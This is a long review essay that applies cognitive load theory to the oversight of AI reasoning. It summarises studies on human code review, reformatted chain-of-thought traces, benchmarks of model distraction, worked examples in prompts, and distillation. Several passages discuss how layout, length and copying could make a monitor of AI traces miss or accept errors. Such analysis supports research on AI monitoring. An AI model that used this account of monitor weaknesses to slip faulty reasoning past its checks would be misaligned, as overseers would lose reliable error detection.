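Martella, Lawson and Robinson report, in an abstract on Landmark College's research blog, that most of the cognitive load studies they examined from 2020 and 2023 used rigorous designs. But random assignment can show only that a presentation raised students' scores, not that it did so by reducing load.

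Comparing versions of a trace is easier with language models than with students. A student who has seen the full solution brings that knowledge to every later version, but a model can read each version with no memory of the others. An experimenter can therefore show the same monitor every version and compare its errors step by step.

### Performance without learning, and learning from errors

The experiment that led Sweller to cognitive load theory also shows why learning and performance need separate tests. University students had to turn one number into another using only two operations, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 69. The solution was always to alternate the two. For example, 31 becomes 93, then 24, then 72, then 3. Most students solved the puzzles easily, but very few noticed the rule they had been following.

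Research on erroneous examples comes a little closer to checking. These are worked examples with at least one wrong step, and students learn from them by working out what went wrong. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) pooled 177 effect sizes from 42 papers and found an average benefit of only 0.136 (in g, a measure similar to d) compared with correct examples or problem-solving. At that size, the average student who studied erroneous examples would outscore about 55 percent of the others, compared with 50 percent if there were no benefit. The benefit was larger when the material explained the errors or prompted students to explain them.

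An operator could easily prompt a monitor to explain each step in the same way. The meta-analysis is only weak evidence that this would help the monitor find errors, because it measured how much students learned rather than how many errors they found.

The role of prior knowledge is also unsettled. Among the studies that Wesenberg and colleagues review, three found that erroneous examples helped students with more knowledge, one found that they helped only students with less, and three found no such difference. Where knowledgeable students gained more, they may have had spare working memory, as cognitive load theory would suggest, or they may simply have known enough to see what was wrong.

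Wesenberg and colleagues then taught 83 university students a set of arithmetic techniques with one correct and one erroneous example. The order of the examples had no overall effect on learning. Students who saw the correct example first experienced less mental load, but those who saw the erroneous one first judged their own learning more accurately. The easier presentation therefore did not produce better judgement in this study, although students were judging their own learning rather than someone else's reasoning.

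### Code review

Software developers routinely do code review, in which one developer reads another's proposed change to a program and looks for defects before it goes into use. For *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli studied 50 people, nearly all of them professional developers, who each reviewed one small and two large changes to an unfamiliar text editor. The changes contained 22 defects, most of which the researchers had planted. Afterwards, 45 of the reviewers took a working memory test in which they had to remember letters while doing arithmetic.

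Six of the defects were "delocalised", meaning that a reviewer had to combine information from different parts of the code to find them, or at least to find them easily. In one, a line of code passed two column positions in the order "to, from" to a procedure that expected "from, to". Each piece of code looked fine alone. The other 16 defects were local, such as a check whose limit was off by one.

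Reviewers with higher working memory scores tended to find more delocalised defects. The rank correlation was 0.24 for these defects and −0.01 for local ones, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the reviewers in the same order. This is the best evidence here that limited working memory affects how well people check a text, and the effect appears for roughly the defects that cognitive load theory would predict.

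The relationship was modest, however, and doesn't prove cause and effect. Reviewers seemed to need high scores to find many delocalised defects, but high scores weren't enough. Reviewers who took more time or reviewed code more often also found more of these defects. The result also can't separate element interactivity from split attention, because a delocalised defect involves both combining facts and finding them in different places.

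The size of the change made a bigger difference. Reviewers found 59 percent of the defects in the small change and 35 percent of those in the large ones. Because some defects are harder to find than others, Baum and colleagues also compared defects of a single kind, swapped values like the column positions above. In the small change, which showed 31 lines of code, 38 of 50 reviewers found the swap. One large change showed 490 lines and contained two swaps. Of the 25 reviewers who got it as their first large review, 9 found one swap and 8 found the other.

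This is some evidence against the prediction that a trace's length matters little in itself, since the same kind of mistake became much harder to find in a longer text. But cognitive load may not have been the cause. If it had been, the larger change should have hurt reviewers with low working memory scores the most, and there was no reliable sign of this. The reviewers also went through the 490 lines at about 20 lines a minute, compared with fewer than 4 a minute for the small change, so they may have skimmed. A language model processes every token of its input, so it can't skim in this way.

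Baum and colleagues also tested something close to moving a premise next to its use. They showed reviewers the parts of each large change in different orders, some of which kept related parts together while others scattered them. Eighteen reviewers saw one change in a good order and the other in a bad order, with each file kept intact. Their median rate was 8.7 defects found per hour with the good order and 5.5 with the bad one. The gap was wider among the 11 reviewers with lower working memory scores, whose median rates were 10.1 and 5.3.

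Neither difference was statistically significant. In another group of 18, whose orders could mix parts of different files, the good order had the higher median but the lower mean. The experiment also had fewer participants than the researchers planned, so it leaves open whether order matters. *Breaking the Alphabet*, a 2026 paper on the same question, still finds that little is known about how file order affects review, and that most popular tools default to alphabetical order.

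Changing what the reviewer does may be more effective than rearranging the text. Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, reports on a University of Zurich study by the psychologist Pavlína Wurzel Gonçalves in which checklists made searching code for errors more efficient. A monitor's instructions can also include a checklist, however the trace is laid out.

### Reasoning traces redesigned for people

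None of this research shows that a layout that helps people learn also helps them find errors. The most direct test, *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026), found no such benefit. Schröppel used cognitive load theory to design a new format for reasoning traces and asked people to check them. Each step gives its goal, the facts it relies on and a partial result, so a reader can check it without remembering the rest of the solution. Clicking on a step highlights the earlier steps it depends on.

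The format did not make the main model, Llama 3.3 70B, worse at solving problems, and it raised the accuracy of a much smaller model from 37 to 49 percent. Schröppel then asked 80 people to check four of the larger model's solutions to grade-school word problems. Two of the solutions were right and two were wrong. Thirty-seven people read the new format and 43 read ordinary traces.

| | New format | Ordinary trace |
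|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong solutions put right after feedback | 36% | 60% |
| Readers who recognised at least one mistake | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |

People found the new format significantly easier and more useful, but it made no significant difference to how well they judged solutions or corrected mistakes. The correction figures cover only the readers who had recognised a mistake. The margin of error on judgement runs from about 17 percentage points worse to 5 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely.

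The last row is the most worrying for anyone who wants to use such traces for oversight. Nearly two thirds of the people who read the new format never recognised a mistake, although half the solutions they saw were wrong. The difference between the groups falls just short of the usual threshold for significance, so it may be due to chance. The groups also read different solutions, and subtler errors in one set could explain the difference. But we would expect this pattern if clear, orderly steps made people more inclined to trust them, as students trust a worked example.

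Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the format's benefits. The new traces were about three times as long (1,089 tokens on average, compared with 345). Some of the extra length came from hidden formatting tags, and some came from self-contained steps, which spell out context that an ordinary trace leaves implicit.

Cognitive load theory offers a similar explanation. The participants had all completed high school, so most were probably not novices at grade-school arithmetic. The restated facts would suit beginners but be redundant for these readers. But de Jong objects to this kind of after-the-fact explanation, and the experiment can't confirm it because Schröppel measured neither the readers' cognitive load nor their knowledge of mathematics.

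## Experiments that change how problems are shown to models

Schröppel's redesigned traces differed from ordinary ones in length, wording and layout, so it is hard to say why they failed to help. Experiments on language models can be easier to interpret, because researchers can change one thing about a problem at a time.

In the experiments that changed how problems were shown, models solved the problems but did not check reasoning traces. The results therefore help to show which texts are hard to follow, but not how often a monitor would miss an error.

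### CogLoadBench

Gupta and colleagues designed the most systematic of these tests, a benchmark called CogLoadBench with three kinds of problem. In the contextual reasoning problems, the model follows a five-step chain of invented names (Wesalu becomes Wigaha, Wigaha becomes Huna, and so on) and says where the chain began. The mathematics problems are running totals. In one, Julia has 276 tarts, hands out 4 sets of 11, gets back 19 and loses 10, which leaves 241. In the analogy problems, the model works out from examples which symbol to add to a short code and applies the same rule to a new code.

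Gupta and colleagues gave models target problems to solve, mostly in prompts that also contained other problems to ignore. They changed five things, one at a time: the number of other problems, how closely these resembled the target problem, whether the model had a second task, the order of the steps, and whether the prompt named every element explicitly. They tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, using 200 problems of each kind for each change. The table gives the models' average accuracy, in percent, before and after some of the changes.

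| Change to the prompt | Mathematics | Contextual reasoning | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 19 other problems | 89.3 → 86.8 | 93.3 → 90.8 | 75.5 → 38.3 |
| Add 49 other problems | 89.3 → 75.3 | 93.3 → 78.6 | not tested |
| Make the other problems similar | 87.8 → 79.7 | 93.8 → 97.8 | 52.3 → 21.0 |
| Add a word-counting task | 88.3 → 82.2 | 97.2 → 94.8 | 45.0 → 40.8 |
| Shuffle steps within each problem | 89.5 → 76.3 | 97.9 → 95.4 | 49.7 → 29.0 |
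| Shuffle steps across problems | 89.5 → 55.1 | 97.9 → 83.7 | 49.7 → 18.5 |
| Leave an element unstated | 88.9 → 81.0 | 91.3 → 54.4 | 48.6 → 37.3 |

In mathematics and contextual reasoning, the changes that lowered accuracy most added hardly any text. Shuffling the steps of ten mathematics problems together lowered accuracy by 34.4 percentage points, although the prompt contained the same sentences. Adding 19 whole problems lowered it by only 2.5 points. These results fit the predictions that length itself matters little, at least until the prompt becomes very long, and that models make more errors when related facts are far apart.

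Distance can't be the whole explanation, because shuffling the steps only within each problem keeps them within five lines of one another and still lowered scores in mathematics by 13.2 points. The order of Julia's gains and losses doesn't change the total, but it can affect how a reader understands them. If "Julia owns 276 tarts" comes after the line in which Julia gets back 19, a model that doesn't use the line numbers may treat 276 as the new total. A story told out of order is also unlike most of the text that models train on. Gupta and colleagues did not control for the perplexity of the prompts, so the familiarity account could explain part of the fall.

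Contextual reasoning fell most, by 36.9 points, when the prompt replaced a name with a reference to the previous line. Instead of "Rodipu is converted into Tisape", the prompt read "The latter is converted into Tisape", with Rodipu named at the end of the line before. By the element count, this adds one short search, which should not overload a model. More likely, the models followed the chain by matching names, and "the latter" gave them no name to match. A trace that refers to "this value" or "the previous result" may cause the same trouble for a small monitor, and naming the value instead would avoid it with only a few extra words.

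The analogies are weaker evidence because the models may have lacked information rather than capacity. When similar problems surround the target, the prompt shows five sets of examples from the same subject, and only one set follows the rule that the model is supposed to apply. The printed instructions don't seem to identify that set, and they tell the model to ignore the numbers that label the pairs. A model that picked a set at random would be right 20 percent of the time, which is close to the models' average of 21.0 percent.

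CogLoadBench also does not test the prediction about repetition, because the added material is always another problem or task, never a true statement repeated from the target problem. The prompts asked for only a brief explanation before the answer, so the results apply best to monitors that give quick verdicts.

### Whether weaker models suffer more

If overload causes these drops, the same change should cause a larger drop in a weak model than in a strong one. The three Qwen3 models allow the cleanest comparison because they belong to one family and differ mainly in size. The next table shows how many percentage points each lost.

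| Change to the prompt | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 49 other problems | 16.5 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| Mathematics, similar problems | 10.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Mathematics, steps shuffled across problems | 38.5 | 25.0 | 33.0 |
| Mathematics, element unstated | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Contextual reasoning, 49 other problems | 10.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Contextual reasoning, steps shuffled across problems | 27.5 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
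| Contextual reasoning, element unstated | 44.0 | 46.0 | 23.5 |
| Analogies, steps shuffled across problems | 32.0 | 29.5 | 53.0 |

The best support for the load account comes from shuffling the contextual reasoning problems. All three models solved between 96 and 99 percent of the ordered problems, so a ceiling can't explain why shuffling reduced the smallest model's score by about nine times as much as the largest's. Adding clutter to mathematics problems shows the same trend, even though the largest model had the lowest score of the three without clutter.

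But shuffled mathematics shows no such trend, and the differences for unstated elements in mathematics are small enough to be due to chance. In the analogies, the largest model lost the most percentage points because it started higher, at 68.5 percent compared with 38.5 percent for the smallest. Both lost roughly four fifths of their correct answers.

Across model families, size is a poor predictor of how much added load hurts performance. Gemma3, with 12 billion parameters, lost 34.5 points in contextual reasoning when the prompt contained 49 other problems, more than three times as much as the smallest Qwen3 model. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, did better at mathematics when it also had to remember three words (73.0 percent, up from 58.5), and better at contextual reasoning with four other problems in the prompt than with none (93.5 percent, up from 80.0). The load account can't explain why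 a second task would help. Perhaps the extra material made it clearer what kind of answer to give.

Gupta and colleagues also asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models questions about real documents, and scored the answers from 0 to 100 by how far their words overlapped with the correct ones. Adding 49 passages from other contracts to a question about one contract lowered every model's score by 24 to 29 points, so the stronger models lost about as much as the weaker ones. But a passage from another contract may also contain a good answer to the question, in which case no reader could do much better. With scientific papers, adding six extra papers lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by about 15 points and the weaker Qwen3 models' scores by about 30.

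### The Extraneous Load Score

Gupta and colleagues built the Extraneous Load Score because a drop in accuracy doesn't show whether a prompt was badly presented or just hard. The score uses 30 measurements of a model's internal activity while it reads a prompt, before it writes anything. They cover how strong the activity is, how concentrated it is, how much it changes from one layer to the next, and how closely the model's representation of the question matches its representation of the rest of the prompt. A small neural network, trained separately for each language model, learns to tell awkward versions of a problem from plain ones and gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1.

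They tested the score by its AUC, which is how often it ranks an awkward prompt above a plain one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect score gets 1. On new problems, the AUC was at least 0.92 for four of the five changes and 0.71 for the fifth, unstated elements. By comparison, prompt length detected added problems perfectly, but its AUC averaged only 0.57 on the other changes.

The score also distinguishes how a problem is presented from how hard it is. When Gupta and colleagues made the mathematics harder, for example by writing "7 boxes of 9 stickers" instead of "63 stickers", accuracy fell by 16.9 points. Making the analogies harder lowered accuracy by 56.6 points. In both cases, the score changed by only about 6 percent of its usual gap between plain and awkward prompts, rising for mathematics and falling for analogies.

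The score responds only to presentation, because its developers trained it to recognise particular layouts. This makes it useful for diagnosis, but it doesn't measure how close a model is to its limit, which would depend on intrinsic and extraneous load together. It also doesn't measure how much harm a layout does. The score is worst at detecting unstated elements, which did the most damage in contextual reasoning, and it detects added problems perfectly even though small numbers of them did little harm in two of the three kinds of problem.

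A harder test is whether a score trained on four of the changes recognises the fifth.

| Change left out of training | AUC without it | AUC after 4 example pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of other problems | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Order of steps | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Similarity of other problems | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Unstated elements | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Second task | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The score was close to guessing on three of the five unseen changes. It should have recognised all five if every awkward presentation used up the same capacity and left the same internal mark. A shared mark could still exist outside Gupta and colleagues' 30 measurements, but for now a developer who wants to detect a certain kind of awkward trace would need examples of that kind.

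They also tried to reduce load directly by weakening the activity their measure associated with load as a model read real documents. This raised task scores by an average of 0.42 points, whereas adding documents lowered them by more than 20. So either the load score is largely a by-product of whatever causes the errors, or the intervention was too crude to remove the cause.

### Longer and more complex puzzles

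CogLoadBench varies presentation while leaving the problem alone. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2025), in *CogniLoad*, also vary the problem. Their puzzles describe several people and then list changes to them in order, such as "The people wearing green socks listen to electronic music." At the end the model has to say, for instance, what colour of socks Brent is wearing. Three settings control the puzzle:

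- difficulty, from 1 to 10, which sets how many people, attributes and conditions interact,
- length, from 20 to 250 statements,
- relevance, the percentage of statements that change the person in the question, from 5 to 95.

Kaiser and colleagues tested 22 reasoning models and found that puzzle length reduced accuracy the most. One model with 70 billion parameters fell from 89 percent correct on puzzles with 20 statements to 66 percent on puzzles with 50. With 250 statements, only GPT-5 (76 percent) and OpenAI's o3 (68 percent) solved more than half the puzzles.

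In these puzzles a longer text also means a longer calculation, and mistakes accumulate, so this result need not contradict the prediction that length matters little in itself. If every statement mattered and a model handled each one correctly 99.5 percent of the time, however many came before, it would solve about 90 percent of the puzzles with 20 statements and 29 percent of those with 250, without ever being overloaded. A monitor is in a better position because it can check each step against the intermediate results in the trace.

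A length limit also caused some of the fall. Kaiser and colleagues capped the puzzle and the model's response at a combined total of about 32,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash hit the cap on 280 of its 350 longest puzzles, and the benchmark counted these as failures.

Difficulty is the setting closest to element interactivity, and every model did worse as it rose. Between levels 1 and 3, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 100 to 97 percent, while smaller models lost 10 to 25 points. However, percentages can hide changes when accuracy is close to 100 percent. Kaiser and colleagues also fitted a curve to each model's odds of success, meaning the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. Each extra level of difficulty cut GPT-5's odds by about a third and those of Qwen3 1.7B, one of the weakest models, by about a sixth. Weak models can guess some answers, which limits their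 decline, but the fitted curves do not show that complexity hurts them disproportionately.

Unexpectedly, many models did worst when between 25 and 50 percent of the statements were relevant, and better when almost none or almost all were. In a puzzle with 100 statements, the person in the question changes 5 times when almost none are relevant and 95 times when almost all are, so a puzzle with more distraction also has less to work out. The middle may be hardest because it combines a fair amount of distraction with a fair amount to work out. Because the two vary together, the share of relevant statements is not a clean measure of extraneous load.

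Cognitive load theory's most distinctive prediction here is that distraction should matter more as difficulty rises. Kaiser and colleagues could test this with their design, but they left interactions between the three settings for later work.

### Irrelevant text and its resemblance to the task

Adapala tried to separate the effect of irrelevant text from the effect of prompt length. The benchmark has 200 questions that require facts from several passages of financial filings, encyclopedia articles and similar sources. In one condition, unrelated passages alternate with the useful ones. In another, all the unrelated passages come first. A third pads the prompt to the same length with neutral filler, such as sentences from old books.

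Gemini 2.0 Flash got 85 percent correct on the clean version. Its score fell to 82 percent when unrelated passages made up a fifth of the prompt, 78 percent when they made up half, and 72 percent when they made up four fifths. It scored 82 percent with neutral filler and 78 percent with all the unrelated passages placed first, but neither score differed significantly from the clean version.

Adapala attributes this to irrelevance rather than length, but sentences from old books are just as irrelevant to a question about a company's accounts. The harmful passages presumably look more like the useful ones, which agrees with the effect of similar problems on mathematics in CogLoadBench. A monitor reading a long trace may face this more harmful kind of irrelevant text, since an abandoned attempt at a problem looks a lot like the attempt that the model finally used.

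The result depends on one model. GPT-4o's score fell from 65 to 55 percent, but the trend was not significant, and about a third of its responses originally lacked a final answer. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored zero on every version, as did the smaller Llama and Mistral models. For a model that large, a zero could come from the exact-match scoring rather than the difficulty of the questions. Repeating each question ten times adds little evidence, because the models ran with randomness turned off.

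### Worked solutions in the prompt

Cognitive load theory's best-known advice is to show novices worked solutions. For years, developers did the same with language models by putting a few solved problems in the prompt before the new one, without further training. This practice has since become doubtful for models that reason at length, and DeepSeek's developers have warned that such examples may harm their reasoning models' performance.

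The old examples might just have been too poor for newer models. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving five smaller models long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, to the problems most similar to each question. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high school students, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 percent and three lowered it by up to 35 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percent with one example and 4 to 8 percent with three. Two of the five models had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so unfamiliar style can't explain why those two got worse.

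Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Models may mistake a similar problem for the same one and copy its steps, or they may fail to carry over the strategy that would have helped. In one case, the new problem did not allow anyone to sit between two other people. The example was about neighbouring pairs, and the model concluded that no two people could sit side by side, a much stricter rule.

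The illustration of copying is less convincing. The problem was about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model copied the example's claim that the digits split into two groups that each add up to 18, but not the argument for it. The claim is also true for this problem, because no other split makes the number divisible by 11.

When a model reasoned with a worked example in view but wrote its answer from its own reasoning alone, it did better than with the example present throughout, but still worse than with no example. In a longer procedure, the model compares the example problem with the new one, extracts a strategy, and then solves the new problem without seeing the old solution. This raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME 2025 from 34 to 48 percent. Much of the gain may come from the extra computation, since on three smaller models the procedure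 beat a simple vote among three answers by only 1.3 to 2.7 points. That is less than one problem on a 30-problem exam.

Examples can also change how a model solves a problem without lowering its accuracy. In *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 sixty kinds of task that required inferring hidden quantities from data and then applying a scientific law. For instance, the model had to work out the room temperature and the rate of cooling before predicting when an object would reach 30 degrees. Some prompts included ten examples with inputs and answers but no working.

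| Subject | Correct without examples | Correct with ten examples | Solutions derived from a law, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3% | 72.7% | 100.0% → 80.3% |
| Chemistry | 66.0% | 59.8% | 91.8% → 81.3% |
| Physics | 85.0% | 85.2% | 99.8% → 93.8% |
| Biology | 71.2% | 72.5% | 87.8% → 74.7% |
| Geoscience | 55.3% | 68.7% | 85.7% → 65.7% |

The examples followed laws the model already knew, but in every subject it relied less on those laws and more on fitting a pattern to the numbers. The change lowered accuracy in economics, where its knowledge had worked well, and raised accuracy in geoscience, where it had often used the right law with the wrong convention. Three other models also got worse at economics and better at geoscience.

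Changing how a problem is presented can greatly reduce accuracy even when the number of interacting elements stays the same. When Jang and colleagues replaced the scientific terms with invented names but kept the mathematics the same, GPT-5.2's accuracy without examples fell to between 2.5 and 14 percent. The model had relied on the familiar terms to identify which law to use. This is a failure of knowledge or familiarity, but researchers who measured only accuracy could easily mistake it for overload.

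### Expertise reversal or copying

These harms look rather like expertise reversal. Worked examples helped earlier, weaker models and hurt newer, stronger ones, and Jang and colleagues' examples did the most harm in the subject where GPT-5.2 was strongest.

Two details weaken the resemblance to expertise reversal. Wang and colleagues found that every model got worse with examples, including the smallest, but expertise reversal requires that the same guidance help some readers. The pattern across subjects is also inconsistent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 98.3 percent of the biology tasks without examples and 98.9 percent with them, so knowing a subject well doesn't in itself make examples harmful.

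Another condition in Jang and colleagues' study is even harder to reconcile with expertise reversal. They gave GPT-5.2 a worked solution with the formula and full derivation for the task it was about to do. If surplus guidance burdens a reader who already knows the material, the solution should have lowered accuracy in economics, where the model scored 88.3 percent without examples. Accuracy there instead rose to 99.7 percent, and it reached at least 98.6 percent in every other subject. Jang and colleagues call this copying a procedure. When the worked solutions came from other tasks in the same subject, the model scored 77.5 percent in economics, well below its score without examples.

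Copying explains all of these results better than overload does. Models tend to follow a solution they are shown, which helps when the solution fits the problem and hurts when it only seems to fit.

This tendency could be worse for a monitor than overload. A monitor reads a worked solution to the same problem it has to judge, and GPT-5.2 followed the text almost perfectly in that situation. Jang and colleagues used only correct solutions, so their experiment can't show whether the model would have followed a wrong one as closely. If it would, writing out every step would make a faulty trace easier to follow and to accept. Wang and colleagues' remedy of hiding the example doesn't transfer directly, because a monitor has to see the trace to judge it, but the monitor could solve the problem itself before reading the trace.

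## Distillation experiments: which traces small models learn from

Distillation, unlike a worked solution in a prompt, changes the small model itself. In distillation experiments, the smallest models seem to learn least from the fullest traces, which appears hard to reconcile with cognitive load theory.

### Long traces and short ones

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained two versions of each of ten models on solutions to MATH, a standard collection of mathematics problems. One version learned from short solutions and the other from long ones. The short solutions came from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which goes fairly directly to an answer. The long ones came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that tries an approach, rechecks it and backtracks. Both sets covered the same problems, which both teacher models had solved. The scores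 are average percentages over five mathematics tests.

| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 |
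| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 |

In both families, long traces start to help between 3 billion and 7 or 8 billion parameters. The exact point is uncertain because all five tests count equally and two of them are tiny. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and two problems account for 1.3 of the 3.1 points that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost.

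The size of the teacher mattered less. When Li and colleagues compared solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with solutions from a 3-billion-parameter one, three of the ten students did better with the smaller teacher, by at most 3.5 points.

Long traces hurt a 1.5-billion-parameter model with extra training in mathematics significantly less than they hurt the general model of the same size. The harm therefore can't be due to size alone, and Li and colleagues suspect that small models lack the knowledge the traces require. On the load account, a long trace demands too much of a small student at once. The result favours the knowledge account over any version of the load account in which size fixes capacity. It is weaker evidence against cognitive load theory itself, in which knowledge also reduces load.

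The familiarity account also has some support. The words whose probability shifted most during training were stylistic, such as "wait" and "But", so the long traces were written in a style the students did not already use. Small students also picked up the length. In one comparison, answers averaged 3,385 tokens after training on long traces and 576 after training on short ones. Li and colleagues describe a small student that kept repeating its thoughts and never stopped, a failure that earns no marks regardless of what the student has learned.

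### Guidance and search

The expertise reversal effect, which holds up well in experiments with people, implies that novices need more guidance than experts. In these distillation experiments, however, the novices were small models, and they did better with less text.

One reply is that a long trace records a search, including the wrong turns, so it doesn't give more guidance than a short solution. Sweller's original reason for giving novices worked examples was to spare them the search, so on this view the short solution is the true worked example. Small student models should learn more from it, while larger ones, which can already produce it, can gain from seeing how a search goes. Li and colleagues found this pattern.

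The reply would be hard to defend if weak students also did worse with fuller solutions that contained no search. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *Unveiling the Key Factors for Distilling Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave GPT-4o problems with the correct answers and asked for solutions at six levels of detail, from the bare essentials (level 1) to a comprehensive breakdown (level 6). The sample solutions proceed to the answer without backtracking. The table gives the accuracy of three students, in percent, on three of the seven tests.

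| Test and student | Level 1 | Best level | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic, BLOOM 3B | 15.4 | 24.0 (level 4) | 22.2 |
| Simple arithmetic, Gemma 2B | 59.0 | 67.1 (level 5) | 66.9 |
| Simple arithmetic, Llama 3.2 3B | 69.0 | 74.3 (level 6) | 74.3 |
| Grade-school mathematics, BLOOM 3B | 18.2 | 23.8 (level 3) | 20.9 |
| Grade-school mathematics, Gemma 2B | 49.7 | 53.5 (level 6) | 53.5 |
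| Grade-school mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 59.6 | 63.5 (level 4) | 61.0 |
| Common sense, BLOOM 3B | 57.4 | 57.4 (level 1) | 51.6 |
| Common sense, Gemma 2B | 67.4 | 68.7 (level 3) | 66.0 |
| Common sense, Llama 3.2 3B | 72.6 | 74.1 (level 3) | 71.4 |

Both BLOOM, the weak student, and Llama gained from more detailed solutions in mathematics, so Chen and colleagues' conclusion that stronger students benefit from finer detail while weaker ones learn better from simpler solutions is too strong there. In simple arithmetic, BLOOM scored 6.8 points higher with the fullest solutions than with the sparsest, and Llama scored 5.3 points higher. Over all four mathematics tests, each gained about 2 points. The two students differ mainly on commonsense questions, where BLOOM lost 5.9 points on one test and 4.3 on another, while Llama changed by about a point on each.

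Still, BLOOM did best at a lower level of detail than the stronger students in both kinds of arithmetic, which is the opposite of what expertise reversal predicts. The argument about search can't explain this, because there was no search to leave out. However, the differences in score are small. BLOOM lost 1.8 and 3.0 points between its best level and level 6, and Llama lost 2.5 on grade-school mathematics.

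The levels also don't reliably reflect how many steps a solution shows. One sample problem is to count the ways a teacher can pick one of 11 students at each of four classes. The level 2 solution works through the multiplication (11 × 11 = 121, then 1,331, then 14,641). The level 5 and 6 solutions skip the multiplication and add remarks about the type of problem. If this sample is typical, the highest levels gave BLOOM more commentary rather than more steps, so the redundancy effect could explain the decline. But this is another after-the-fact explanation that nobody has tested.

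Chen and colleagues did separate detail from length, and found that the gain came from the extra steps rather than the extra tokens. Gemma scored 47.6 percent on grade-school mathematics with the sparsest solutions, 46.6 percent when those solutions were padded with filler to match the length of level 5, and 52.9 percent with the real level 5 solutions.

They also tested the familiarity account almost directly by having GPT-4o rewrite solutions in other formats at the same level of detail. Symbolic logic lowered BLOOM 3B's score on elementary science questions from 54.9 to 41.1 percent and Llama 3.2 3B's from 78.8 to 72.1. Unfamiliar notation therefore seems to hurt weak students more, unless the translation into symbols lost information that the words had conveyed. The two models are about the same size, so the difference between them must come largely from their earlier training.

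### Students that training made worse

These comparisons leave out how well the students did before distillation. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated the Qwen experiments with Li and colleagues' published data and code, and also tested the students before distillation. In most cases, distillation had made the student worse, so the original comparison of long and short traces largely measured how much each kind harmed the student.

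The students had already been trained extensively in mathematics, and a few thousand more solutions may have pulled them away from a good starting point. Consistent with this, Kajitsuka and colleagues found less damage in runs with fewer weight updates. This finding also undermines Li and colleagues' proposed remedy of mixing one hard trace with every four easier ones. Li and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter student scored about 46 percent with the mixture and 40 percent with hard traces alone, but the mixture run made only a tenth as many updates. When Kajitsuka and colleagues matched the number of updates, a student that learned only from the large teacher did as well as one that learned from a mixture, or better.

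They then tested the gap on 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. To give training a chance to help, they picked tasks on which the students were far behind the teachers, such as closing a sequence of brackets or tracking objects that people keep swapping. Each teacher contributed all its correct solutions, and every student was smaller than its teacher. Training reliably helped on 11 tasks in the comparison of small and large teachers and on 10 in the comparison of short and long traces.

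A capacity gap should make the weaker teacher or the shorter traces work better for the smallest students, and this advantage should shrink as students grow. They found this pattern in 8 of those 11 tasks for teacher size and in 2 of those 10 for trace length. The averages over all 15 tasks, in percent, show the same contrast.

| Student size | Small teacher | Large teacher | Short traces | Long traces |
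|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.7 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 48.7 |
| 1.5 billion | 67.2 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| 3 billion | 74.6 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| 7 billion | 78.4 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

Only the smallest student did better on average with the small teacher. Students of every size did slightly better with long traces, and the smallest student benefited most, which is the reverse of what Li and colleagues found.

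However, the long traces in this experiment were probably not very long. Students that learned from them wrote about 340 to 450 tokens per answer, compared with 235 to 300 for the others. In the mathematics experiments, the difference was nearly sixfold. The re-examination shows that somewhat longer traces do not harm small students on these tasks, but it barely tests traces of several thousand tokens, which are the most likely to overload a reader.

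The task counts are also rough. Most tests had about 100 questions, so a gap of several points between two student models can easily be chance. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated four tasks three times each and found no consistent pattern, but they chose tasks on which the pattern had been missing or training had not worked, and reran none that had shown it.

Where a strong teacher had a clear advantage, the number of explanations it supplied mattered much more than their quality. On the bracket task, the large teacher solved 90 of the training problems and the small one solved 49, and their students' scores differed by 18.5 points on average. When both teachers taught only the problems they had both solved, the difference shrank to about 3 points.

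### Structure and content

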